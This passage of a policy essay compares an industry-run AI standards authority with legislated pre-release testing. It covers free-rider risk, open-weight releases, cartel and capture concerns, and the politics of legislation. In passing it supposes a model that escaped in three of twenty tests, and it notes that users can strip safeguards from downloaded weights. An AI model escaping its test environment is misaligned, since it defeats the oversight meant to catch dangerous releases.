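In the first stage of Hassabis's proposal, Larch could also release the model without penalty, because the review is voluntary. In the later stage, the release would break the law, so Larch would have a strong reason to fix and retest the model.

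Under a bill drafted by Anthropic, the US Commerce Department could instead ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). The full text is unpublished, so the details may differ. A judge's order would bind any developer, which is a great improvement on a private reprimand. But Larch's model might not meet the bill's threshold. Three escapes in twenty tests are alarming, yet a government lawyer would struggle to prove that they create an imminent risk of harm on that scale. A rule that a model must pass its test is easier to enforce, but it would hold back some models that would have done no harm.

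A developer that never joined the authority could openly skip the tests, keep its incidents private and hire any auditor it likes, because it never agreed to the authority's rules. It could also release a model a month earlier than a member that waits for its test results. It would still have to obey the law, including the EU's AI Act and the California and Illinois statutes where they apply, but those duties don't depend on the authority.

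If Alder publishes its model's weights, the mistake also becomes permanent, because people who have downloaded the model can remove its safeguards and no ruling can recall their copies. Open-weight developers can fairly reply that anyone can examine their models, so outsiders may find a flaw sooner than in a closed one. That helps with detection, but only after the release. Hassabis's later stage would at least stop American companies from offering an open model that had failed, but it probably couldn't keep a determined user from downloading it from a server abroad.

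### How much one outsider matters

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 30 November, Amodei focused his case for a law on non-members. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Even if Anthropic and most of its competitors operate safely, he argued, "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk.

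A self-regulatory body can reduce the risk even if only some developers join. Suppose there are six developers, and each independently has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerously flawed model in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 26%. If membership cuts a developer's chance to 1%, that total falls to about 17% when three developers join and about 6% when all six do.

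The three outsiders may take more risks to catch up while the three members wait for test results. If that raises each outsider's chance from 5% to 8%, the total climbs back to 24%, and the public gains almost nothing from the members' caution. These figures are invented, but they show why the disagreement depends on how non-members would respond to a partial code, which works tolerably well if they carry on as before and very badly if they take more risks.

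### An industry body or a law

Hassabis's best argument for starting with an industry body is that the tests aren't ready. A statute that required developers to pass today's tests might be out of date within months, while a technical body could revise them every quarter. A voluntary stage lets everyone find out which tests work before failing one can block a product. Industry money also pays for staff the government would struggle to hire.

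OpenAI is helping to build the body but hasn't treated it as a replacement for government standards. In the summer, Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum in the Financial Times. It would certify companies and countries, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and compared Amodei's preferred model to the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that could block releases from the start. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that frontier AI needs national and international standards.

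In September, before the November essay, Amodei wrote that the most effective way to control the pace of AI is to regulate every American frontier company, because regulation also covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The November essay sets out five principles for such regulation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model, begin using one internally or prepare to release one. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would run compulsory tests, and the government could block a release or even a training run, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The law would also tie the industry's pace to its progress on safeguards.

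Anthropic's own conduct supports its head's argument, perhaps more than he intended. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build the next one. Anthropic plans to try 14 days by itself. A company that accepts two weeks alone but would accept two or three months if everyone had to is behaving as the free-rider problem predicts. But Anthropic also postponed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which is a real sacrifice for a company that had just listed its shares.

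Amodei thinks voluntary action has some use. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which job candidates who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. This could plausibly spread a practice that attracts staff, such as publishing safety research, but it seems much less likely to persuade a struggling competitor to delay releasing a finished model for three months.

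Hassabis and Amodei disagree less than their slogans suggest, since both want compulsory tests eventually. They differ over whether to wait until the tests have been shown to work, and whether an industry-funded body or a government agency should make the final decisions. Hassabis can point out that Congress may not pass anything for years. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever the Democrats passed. If he is right, there is no real federal alternative to an industry body. Amodei could answer that July's plan had a second stage with legal force, and the September plan, as reported, doesn't. That seems to be the stronger point about the body the companies are actually building.

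Amodei's proposals have so far been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the congressman Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, and that some safety experts think the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

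### A cartel, or a captured regulator

The American Conservative argues that slowing the frontier as Amodei proposes would create an AI cartel, because new companies couldn't bear the burdens that established ones can. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, had similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. He was criticizing Anthropic's support for regulation, as the Standards Authority had not yet been proposed, but the same suspicion applies to a body that the largest developers design for themselves.

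Being a cartel and being captured are different charges. A cartel's members agree to restrict their output, which harms their customers. In a captured system, established firms get rules that suit them, which harms newcomers as well as customers.

The cartel charge is strongest against a coordinated slowdown. If every large developer delays its next model by a month, none loses ground to the others, and each saves or postpones a lot of spending. They would therefore have a commercial reason to agree on a delay, regardless of the safety evidence. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of Amodei's plan within hours of his asking for an antitrust waiver to discuss joint limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The speed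 of the replies doesn't prove a commercial motive, since people who fear the same thing also agree quickly. But the possibility of such a motive is a good reason to let someone other than the developers decide when a slowdown starts and ends.

Capture is a smaller worry under the September plan than it would be under a law, because the authority couldn't stop a newcomer from doing anything. That would change if big customers or insurers required its approval, or if a government wrote its standards into law. Axios points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers don't.

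Supporters reply that the rules would leave small firms alone. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier and wants open-source representatives on the board, and the heaviest duties in California's transparency act apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This answers the complaint about ordinary startups but does less for a company about to reach the frontier, which established developers have most reason to fear. That company would have to cross a threshold set by a body that its future competitors fund.

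In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) takes Amodei's worry about a race to the bottom seriously but objects to leaving the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower one. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but a slowdown would also help Anthropic keep its lead. Anthropic has since acquired public shareholders too, raising $81.3 billion in its share sale on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

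Some critics fear the authority will be strong enough to act as a cartel, while others call it a sham because they expect it to be too weak. Both could be right, because a body can be lenient with members that break its rules and still demand a lot from newcomers seeking approval.

### Would it take the place of a law?

Some critics worry more about the authority's timing than its weakness. If it launches early in 2027, it will do so just as the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, who leads the party in the Senate, has said that AI will be a top priority for the new majority. Opponents of a bill could then argue that the industry has already built a regulator and deserves time to show that it works. Trump, who has already chosen a voluntary accord over new rules, could use the same argument to justify a veto.

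The record since 2023 only partly supports this fear. Developers have signed several voluntary codes, but the EU, California and Illinois have passed laws anyway. Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would require frontier companies operating there to accept independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and that a new regulator would enforce the rules. Congress hasn't passed a comparable law, but the administration's hostility to regulation explains that at least as well as the codes do.

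The authority's defenders can also argue that voluntary rules often lead to a statute. Safety frameworks, for example, were voluntary before California made them compulsory for large developers. If the authority spends two years finding out which tests are reliable and which auditors are competent, Congress could adopt the results instead of starting from nothing. This is the best argument for launching the authority without the government, but it depends on the members eventually wanting a law. Anthropic is already asking for one, so it would be awkward for the authority to lobby against legislation. Some company representatives told The Information that they still hoped for a relationship with the federal government later, but the reports give no date and don't indicate that the three companies have agreed on what that relationship would be.
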